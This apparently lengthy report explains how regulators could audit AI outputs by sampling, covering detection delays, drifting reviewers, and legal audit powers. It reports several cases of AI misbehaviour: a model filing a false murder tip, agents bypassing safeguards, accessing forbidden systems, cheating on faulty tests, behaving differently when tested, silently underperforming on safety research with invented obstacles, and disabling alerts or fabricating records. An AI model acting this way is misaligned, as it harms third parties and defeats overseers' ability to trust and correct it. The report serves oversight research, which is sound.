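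Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. Its engineers later ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the tool from those the public used, so they were partly testing another system. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session logs and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first.

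A small drop in accuracy is hard to detect in a small sample. If accuracy falls from 90% in one version of a system to 87% in the next, an auditor would need about 1,400 random outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

### Failures too rare for the sample

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. An automated process had prompted the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model filled in the site's form as someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" nearby. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

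The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't ban submitting forms. An auditor who checked only whether the model followed its instructions might therefore have passed this run.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Both judgements are reasonable, but the harm stayed small partly because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control caught the tip.

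A random sample would be very unlikely to find failures like this. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports that in an earlier review, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and flagged six where a model had accessed systems it wasn't supposed to reach. A random sample of 299 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. An auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

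Anthropic also reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An auditor would need about 30,000 outputs without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence.

The calibration result can still be correct in such a case, because a system that makes one disastrous mistake in 20,000 outputs has a failure rate below 1%. But the regulator needs another way to look for these mistakes, such as an automated search of the whole log. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Once one case is known, an auditor can therefore look much more closely at everything that shares its likely cause.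 However, an automated search finds only the kinds of mistakes that someone has specified, and few people would have thought to include false murder tips.

### What it costs to notice late

Suppose the letter system suddenly starts getting 1% of its letters wrong, and the auditor checks 300 letters a quarter, spread evenly over the days. The auditor needs 100 checks on average, or about 30 days, to reach the first wrong letter. By then, the agency has sent roughly 830 wrong letters.

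| Letters checked per quarter | Average wait at a 1% failure rate | Average wait at a 5% failure rate | Wrong letters sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 99 days | 20 days | 2,700 |
| 300 | 30 days | 6 days | 830 |
| 1,049 | 9 days | 2 days | 240 |

As in Dodge's factory plan, the failure rate affects only the wait, not the number of wrong letters that get through. The only ways to reduce that number are to check a larger share of the letters or to choose better which ones to check.

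These figures are averages. With 300 checks a quarter and a 1% failure rate, the auditor has a 5% chance of finding no errors in a quarter, during which the agency sends 2,500 wrong letters. The table also assumes that a caseworker checks each sampled letter on the day it goes out. If the auditor instead draws the sample at the end of the quarter, a fault that began on the first day will have affected 2,500 letters before anyone checks one.

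Reporting takes time too. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic needed 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. If the auditor took nine days to report a wrong letter to the agency, about 250 more would go out in the meantime.

### Reviewers who change

Caseworkers may tire, or get used to good letters and read less carefully. Suppose a caseworker catches 95% of wrong letters during the calibration phase but only 70% a year later, while the true failure rate rises from 0.8% to 1.1%. The auditor would measure a failure rate of about 0.76% the first time and 0.77% the second, and would conclude that nothing had changed.

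Evidence from the calibration phase can also stop applying when people start to judge outputs by a different standard. Twenty-seven of the security flaws that the Claude model found in open-source software have official identification numbers. Help Net Security reports that the model rated eight of these as critical, while outside scorers and the software's maintainers rated only one as critical. A regulator who used the model's ratings in the calibration phase and the human ratings afterwards would see the share of critical flaws fall from 30% to 4%, even though the flaws were the same.

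The auditor can test for both problems by adding old letters with settled answers to the current sample, without telling the caseworker which ones they are. If the caseworker now catches only 70% of wrong letters, they will miss at least one of ten old wrong letters 97% of the time. Some of the old letters should be correct, because a caseworker can also become too strict. But in a sample of 92 letters from a good system, nearly all the wrong letters will be ones the auditor added, so the caseworker may learn to recognise them.

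An AI grader's accuracy can change when the system it grades changes. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an update can alter a system's style, which can change how often the grader agrees with people. Lonkar therefore requires a new comparison between the grader and a more trusted reference for every version. A regulator who had measured the grader's error rates only in the calibration phase would need to measure them again after an update.

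### Failures that spread between agents

AI agents often work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's failure can cause others to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The rules told agents to report such a test and forbade writing code just to pass it. Vaid counted writing such code as cheating.

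In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These results are for the OpenAI model that Vaid used for most of the experiments. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

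An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A failure may therefore still spread if an auditor marks it as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents worked honestly. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

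Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the study can't show how often such outbreaks happen in ordinary use. The label experiments are stronger evidence for the cause than the neighbour comparison, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its description in the record. No agent cheated on the second problem, which suggests that an outbreak depends heavily on the task.

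The zero-failure formula assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose cheating has broken out in one of every 30 teams of 256 agents, and 30% of the agents in each affected team cheat, for an overall rate of 1%. If agents cheated independently at that rate, an auditor who read all of one team's outputs would have a 7.6% chance of finding no cheating. With outbreaks, the chance is 29 in 30, or 97%. By the design effect formula, the 256 outputs carry about as much information as three independent ones. The auditor would need clean results from 89 teams to reach 95% confidence.

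Drawing outputs individually from the log of all teams avoids this problem for work already done, as it does for letters that share a cause, but it doesn't help much with predicting the next month. In tests of GPT-4.1, an older model, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, so a good calibration result could be out of date within hours. Tests of individual agents predict a team's behavior even less well.

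### Methods for detecting harmful change

The simplest monitors compare current inputs with those from the calibration phase. They need no human checks and would quickly reveal that the agency was sending more letters that cut a benefit. But many changes in inputs are harmless, and these monitors miss harmful changes that don't affect the inputs. A monitor of users' questions, for example, would have missed Anthropic's routing error.

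*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes tracking failures instead. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the failure rate in the original data and a running lower bound on the current rate. It raises an alarm once the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance. As with an e-process, the bounds remain valid however often the auditor checks them.

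The method needs fresh labels, meaning current outputs that someone has judged right or wrong, and it needs many of these when failures are rare. Suppose the auditor found two wrong letters among 1,049 in the calibration phase, which gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate at 95% confidence. Even with an ordinary lower limit, which is valid for only one look, the auditor would need to find five wrong letters among 300 to show that the rate is now above 0.6%. If the true rate had risen to 1%, the auditor would find that many only 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 letters, or ten quarters' worth at 300 a quarter.

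A regulator can't wait that long, which is a good reason to return to heavy checking after a single wrong letter. That rule reacts much sooner, but with 300 checks a quarter, a system with a 0.2% failure rate would trigger it in 45% of quarters. So a regulator might check more after one wrong letter, but require the stronger evidence before concluding that the system has become worse.

If the operator knows when a change will happen, the auditor can check fewer outputs by running the old and new versions on the same cases, which removes the variation between easy and hard cases from the comparison. Suppose that in 4% of all cases the new version is wrong where the old one was right, and in 1% it is right where the old one was wrong. The auditor then needs about 340 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point drop in accuracy. That means checking 680 outputs, compared with 2,800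 if each version has its own random sample.

Lonkar uses such comparisons in a set of rules for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. The developer freezes the new version before anyone draws the test cases, and can't use those cases to improve it. The new version must do better on at least one goal chosen in advance, without getting noticeably worse on any ability the operator wants to protect. For the second condition, Lonkar compares the new version with a fixed reference version instead of the previous one, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each monthly version may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, a system that starts with a 0.2% failure rate could reach 2.6% after a year without failing a single comparison.

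Lonkar has tested the rules only in a simulation. The rules also rely on Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that assumes very little about the scores and therefore needs large samples. Estimating the difference between two versions to within three percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 6,700 cases, before any allowance for the grader's errors, and few regulators could pay people to check that many.

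After the 2025 failures, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems customers use. After the 2026 failures, it added a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gradual releases for changes that could reduce quality. Gradual releases would help an auditor. If the agency uses a new version for only 5% of its letters, and the auditor moves all 300 quarterly checks to those letters, an average of about 42 wrong letters go out before the auditor finds one, instead of 830.

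Users can provide some labels for free. In both cases, Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the faults, which its own tests had missed at first. A benefits agency could similarly monitor appeals, but people who are overpaid rarely appeal, and an appeal may take months to decide. Privacy rules can also make faults harder to find. Anthropic's limits on access to users' conversations made it harder for engineers to find the 2025 bugs.

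### When to restart calibration

The letter audit already returns to heavy checking after a wrong letter in the sample, a change to the system, a failed control or a full year. The regulator could add rules for the changes that these would miss:

- **New mix of letters:** The auditor recalculates the overall failure rate every quarter using the current mix, and restarts calibration if it exceeds 1%. If the upper limit from the calibration phase is 0.6%, the auditor also restarts once kinds of letter that were missing from that phase make up more than 0.4% of the total, since they could all be wrong.
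- **More complaints or appeals:** The auditor draws an extra sample immediately, even if the agency reports no changes. The regulator should decide in advance how large an increase is needed.
- **Caseworker errors:** If a caseworker passes an old letter that is known to be wrong, a colleague rechecks the letters they have approved since their last successful test. The auditor recalculates the failure rate before deciding whether to restart.
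- **A severe failure found anywhere:** The auditor searches the whole log for the same cause and restarts calibration for the affected group, even if the overall rate is still below 1%.
- **A failure that other agents could see:** The operator removes it from the shared record and warns the other agents. The auditor restarts calibration for every team with access to that record.

When calibration restarts because of a change, the auditor should draw the new sample only from outputs produced after that change. Adding the 1,049 old letters would make the sample larger, but if the failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 2%, an equal mix of old and new letters would have an expected failure rate of only 1.1%.

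## What if the system or its operator behaves differently when checked?

A sample represents the unchecked outputs only if checking doesn't change the outputs in the sample. An operator that wants lighter checking has a reason to take more care during calibration. An AI model can also respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test, even if its operator is honest. Either way, the auditor could measure the sample's failure rate correctly and still be wrong about the outputs people receive.

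### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators used to measure a diesel car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and the driver followed a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

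Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, which expected American diesels to be clean. They drove three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

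Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator then tested updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted what the software did only when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

Testing thousands more cars in the laboratory would not have exposed this. Testing three cars on the road was enough to raise suspicion because every car of the same type ran the same software and the excess was enormous. A small excess, or one that appeared only on unusual journeys, would have taken far more driving to find. The EU added road tests to its approval of new car models in 2017.

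### An operator that relaxes after qualifying

An operator can look better during calibration without special software, simply by having reviewers read more drafts. Suppose that 4% of the benefits agency's AI drafts are wrong and that its reviewers catch 95% of the wrong drafts they read. During the calibration quarter, the agency pays for overtime so that reviewers can read every draft. Only 0.2% of the letters it sends are then wrong, so it has a 98% chance of passing the 1,049-letter test.

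The agency then stops the overtime, and a quarter of the drafts go out unread. The failure rate rises to 1.15%, above the 1% limit, and wrong letters increase from 500 a quarter to almost 2,900. Nobody has changed the AI system, so its change log is empty. The reduced sample of 92 letters would still contain no failures about a third of the time.

Without intending to deceive anyone, the agency may have worked harder before a deadline, or decided that the rules require 1% and that reaching 0.2% is a waste of money. That decision would be reasonable if the auditor were still checking 1,049 letters, but the auditor reduced the sample because of controls that the agency has since weakened. The worst case for Dodge's factory plan, ten times the limit for constant quality, comes from a producer who lowers quality exactly when inspection is reduced.

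The audit's rules can make the problem worse. A heavy quarter takes 957 more hours of checking than a reduced one, and if the agency pays for those hours, it has a reason not to report changes or failures that would restart calibration. A regulator could offset this by treating changes more leniently when the agency reports them than when the auditor discovers them.

The regulator can also make it harder for the agency to time its best performance for the heaviest checks. After each quarter ends, the auditor could decide at random whether to check 1,049 letters or 92, with a one in four chance of the larger number. The average number of letters checked would be the same as with one heavy quarter a year, but the agency wouldn't know in advance which quarters would be checked heavily. For the first calibration, the auditor could include letters from before the agency applied for reduced checking.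 If the failure rate was 2% then and 0.2% afterwards, checking about 470 letters from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Planted errors would expose the unread drafts even faster. If the auditor plants errors in 23 drafts chosen at random from all of them, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will be in the unread quarter. The agency must not know when the auditor will do this, or it could bring back the overtime for that week.

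### Models that recognise a test

Developers often test AI models on prepared cases, which can look quite different from ordinary requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easy it is to tell the two apart. They gave separate copies of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they also searched this reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

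| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning about the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Tests for covert rule-breaking | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the grading | 100% | 76% |
| A public programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |

A model that could tell tests from real use this well, and acted on it, would make a staged calibration phase useless. Suppose it failed 2% of the cases it classified as real and none of those it classified as tests. If it recognised 98.9% of staged cases as tests, the lowest rate Williams and colleagues found for any group of tests, it would fail about one staged case in 4,500, compared with about one case in 53 in real use.

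These copies classified finished records when asked to, so the experiment shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests. It does not show that the model recognises them while working or changes its behaviour as a result. Obvious signs such as exam-style questions seem to explain most of the classifications.

Newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs in one test. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. It also comes without a matching figure for ordinary use. If the model considered the possibility just as often with real users, the test would resemble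 real use in this respect.

Anthropic's tests link a model's suspicion that it is being tested to its behaviour more directly. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from an automated audit, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need to know both to correct a test result for the awareness.

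### Better or worse behaviour in tests

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, supports this. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Training had lowered the rate of covert actions in one model, o3, from 13.0% to 0.4%, but it had also made remarks about being tested more explicit. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

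More recent evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of runs in real use.

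The models' inferences about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would mean ignoring the warning. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

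A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

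A regulator therefore can't assume that a staged test gives the most favourable picture of a system, or apply a standard correction to the result, because the effect of being tested seems to vary with the model, the task and what the test appears to reward.

### Less effort on safety research

A model's behaviour can also depend on what a task appears to be for. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did less work on safety research without telling the user. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist.

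OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

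Open refusals explain little of the difference. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed runs whose reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run that expressed even brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Some tasks involved training models to evade monitors. A cautious model might reasonably decline these, but Astra should have done so openly.

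Both versions were tests, so the experiment doesn't compare tested with untested behaviour, and the six-point gap is not a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI also examined its employees' everyday requests and found that Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). The true rates may be higher, since most of the gap in the experiment came from runs where the reasoning stated no such decision. They may also differ for the public, whose requests rarely resemble those of an AI laboratory.

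An auditor would have struggled to find this in a random sample. Even with access to the reasoning and a reviewer who recognised every explicit case, the auditor would need about 1,200 safety requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Showing that the rate was higher for safety requests would take roughly 11,000 requests of each kind. OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag most of the sessions where staff had noticed the problem. One project had been stuck for days and progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

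### Sampling real logs without warning

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by sampling outputs at random from the operator's log after the system has produced them. Nothing in a benefit application then shows whether an auditor will read the resulting letter. The system may treat every case as a possible test, but it can't treat the 92 sampled letters differently from the other 249,908 that quarter. If it writes better letters because it expects monitoring, all recipients benefit, and the sample still accurately represents the letters sent that quarter.

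Real use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned.

Random selection doesn't solve the overtime problem, because an agency that pays for overtime throughout the calibration phase improves every letter in that quarter's log.

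Before a new model goes into use, there is no log of its outputs to sample. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had the new one write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

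The method was less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It also predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual figure was 35.2. A regulator could use such a simulation to decide whether a new version needs urgent attention, but would still have to sample that version's real outputs.

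### What the log can't reveal

Unannounced sampling doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise the failure. A caseworker can compare a benefit amount with the case file, but if an AI agent reports that a task is impossible, the reviewer may have to attempt the task to check. The auditor could give a sample of these tasks to a different model, although the two models may share a weakness. Automated monitors may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening.

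The log also has to be complete. If 2% of letters never reach it, even a perfect result for the rest can't rule out an overall failure rate of 2%. Records can be missing for innocent reasons. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations. An AI agent can also interfere with records. OpenAI reports one that turned off security alerts after misreading a user's instruction not to send messages, and others that made up replacement records in adversarial tests. The operator should therefore keep the log where the system can't change it.

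Serious failures may also depend on situations too rare to turn up in a random sample, or even in the whole log. To study those failures, someone has to create unusual situations on purpose, and the system may again recognise them as tests. OpenAI uses AI agents for this, and the agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend paying attention to a bad result in such a test even if the model thought the situation was simulated. The result shows that the model can behave that way, though not how often it would in real use. A good result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. The auditor can roughly estimate how much weaker by also staging common situations and comparing the results with real cases from the log. If the two differ even for ordinary cases, a good result in a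 staged emergency should count for very little.

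## Could regulators use reduced audits of AI outputs today?

In the letter audit, the regulator could see every output, choose which ones to check, learn of changes to the system, and return to heavy checking when something went wrong. Current laws grant some of these powers, but often to an auditor hired by the company being audited rather than to the regulator.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

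The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits and requires auditors to assess inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, as in the audit risk model. Its recitals (introductory notes) apply this to applications built on large language models, such as a platform's chatbot. The auditor should first assess the provider's controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

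The provider must give the auditor access to its computer systems and all the data needed for the audit, including personal data. Before the audit begins, it must also hand over a description of its controls and all its past and present measurements of them. With a similar rule for AI, an auditor could check whether the operator's reviewers caught more errors during the calibration phase than before or after it.

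The auditor chooses the sample without interference from the provider and has to justify its size in the audit report. The sample must represent the whole period, and the auditor has to consider any relevant changes to the service during that time.

An auditor could already use something like the two-phase design under these rules. Earlier audits count as evidence in the risk assessment, so a good record could support a smaller sample the next year. But each audit has to cover the time since the last one, so the auditor couldn't rely on the old sample alone.

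The regulation also allows auditors to cut direct checks too far. They must test the controls behind every obligation, but they have to test compliance only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. Otherwise they can rely on analysing records and other information. An auditor who trusted the controls might therefore read no outputs, whereas the European Court of Auditors (ECA) requires 30 direct checks even when controls are excellent. One recital recommends tests for algorithmic systems, but recitals aren't binding.

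The decision to check more also belongs mainly to the auditor. An auditor who has reasonable doubts must gather more evidence. These doubts can arise from an event during the audit or from Commission guidance. The Commission can therefore prompt more checks, but to order them directly, it would have to use its own investigative powers under the DSA.

### What the published audits covered

The published reports offer less assurance about AI systems than these rules might lead one to expect. In its audit of Google Play (Google, 2025), the accounting firm EY tested controls only as far as needed to judge compliance and gave no opinion on whether they were effective. It examined some aspects of some algorithmic systems and expressly gave no assurance about their design, operation or monitoring. It also warned against assuming that the results would hold in later periods. A regulator therefore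 couldn't treat such a report as a successful calibration phase.

The report also came late. EY's audit covered June 2024 to May 2025, and the firm finished collecting evidence on 27 August 2025. By then, a failure from the first day was almost 15 months old.

BDO's audit of the social network X, published by X (2025), covered 75 requirements. BDO reached a positive conclusion on 51 of them, sometimes with comments. Another 14 had no relevant cases during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of the controls. It did not test the remaining 10, which included the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, because the Commission had opened formal proceedings about them.

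BDO said it couldn't design suitable tests because it lacked documents on the reasons for the proceedings. That may be a fair reason not to give an opinion, but it meant nobody audited the areas where the regulator already suspected a problem. A regulator using reduced audits should require heavier checking when an investigation is open, and give the auditor enough information to do it.

The overall opinions would also make a poor trigger for reduced checking, because a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. Compact (2026), using data from KPMG, which audits platforms under the DSA, reports that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second year of audits. Only one received a fully positive opinion, and one other received a positive opinion with comments. Yet only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the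 year before. If each of 75 obligations independently had a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, a platform would avoid a negative opinion only about 1% of the time. A regulator could instead reduce checking separately for each obligation or kind of output.

### The EU AI Act and New York's hiring law

The DSA would not cover the benefits agency, which isn't an online platform. The EU's AI Act is more relevant, because it classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets a benefit. Such a system must log events automatically, and the agency must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The supplier must monitor how the system performs in use and report serious incidents.

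These logs may not be enough for the letter audit, which needs the final letter and the case file as well as a record that the system ran. If logs are kept only for the six-month minimum, an auditor who samples once a year might find that half of the year's logs no longer exist. Sampling every quarter would avoid this problem.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

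New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs and promotions only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the auditor divides 24 by 30 to get a ratio of 0.8 for women.

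This audit needs no reference check, because nobody has to decide whether a particular candidate deserved the job. A computer can count every recorded decision, so there is usually no sample to reduce. But a tool that chose candidates at random would probably get excellent ratios, so the law is little help in measuring how often a system is wrong.

| Power needed | DSA audit rules | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Local Law 144 |
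|---|---|---|---|
| See the outputs | Auditor can demand all necessary data | Authorities can request the logs | Auditor uses past decisions or test data |
| Choose the sample | Auditor, without interference | No sampling rule | No sampling rule |
| Learn of changes | Auditor must consider changes during the period | A substantial modification requires a new assessment before use | New audit each year, whatever has changed |
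| Return to heavy checking | Auditor must gather more evidence if in doubt | Authorities can investigate a risky system and order corrections | No such rule |

None of these three laws sets a smaller sample for an AI system that has proved reliable. The DSA rules come closest, because they let the strength of the controls influence the tests. The AI Act's rule on modifications may not cover changes that matter to an auditor. For example, a new prompt might not count as a substantial modification, even if it doubled the failure rate.

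A public agency may be the easiest place to start, because government auditors often already have access to its records. For instance, the inspector general who reviewed 160 automated decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs didn't need a special AI law to do so. The agency could use its contract with the AI supplier to require notice of every new version and the right to keep using the old one while the auditor recalibrates.

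### Voluntary audits in the United States

American AI companies have agreed to outside audits that no law requires. In September 2026, company leaders signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the accord contains "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the accord has no legal weight but raises the possibility of turning its recommendations into law later.

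The White House added dates on 3 December, after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment, so that they don't access computer systems in unexpected ways |
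| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards. At first, they could assess how a company had designed its controls but would have little evidence of how well new controls worked. If a control began operating on 31 January and the auditor wanted three months of evidence, the first result would come in May.

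The commitments could eventually produce the tests of controls that a reduced audit needs. But the ones that Reuters lists don't include letting the auditor or the government draw a random sample of outputs. And because the accord isn't binding, the government can't use it to make a company return to heavier checking.

### Two proposals for auditing AI developers

Two recent proposals describe more complete audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Both focus on a company's safety practices rather than on sampling everyday outputs, but they cover the same questions about controls and the age of evidence.

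In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits by outsiders with access to a company's confidential information. These auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practices. The auditors would look at the whole company, because a test of one component can miss failures in how people use or supervise it.

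The proposal defines four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels, where auditors depend more on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

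If the auditor has to take the operator's word that its controls are reliable or its log is complete, the regulator should rely little on those controls and keep the sample large.

Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of audits by how fast the thing being audited changes. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for fast changes such as those in a model's behaviour or settings. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if one stopped being true. In the letter audit, a new model ends the reduced phase for the same reason. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have professional reasons to favour more auditing, but the case for letting findings lapse doesn't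 depend on who carries out the audits.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, look at auditors inside the company who report directly to its board. They distinguish three kinds of audit by how quickly the results go out of date:

| What the auditor examines | How fast the evidence weakens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and abilities | Fast | High |
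| Surrounding systems, such as logging, access controls and monitoring | At a medium rate | Medium |
| Governance, such as board oversight and release decisions | Slowly | Low |

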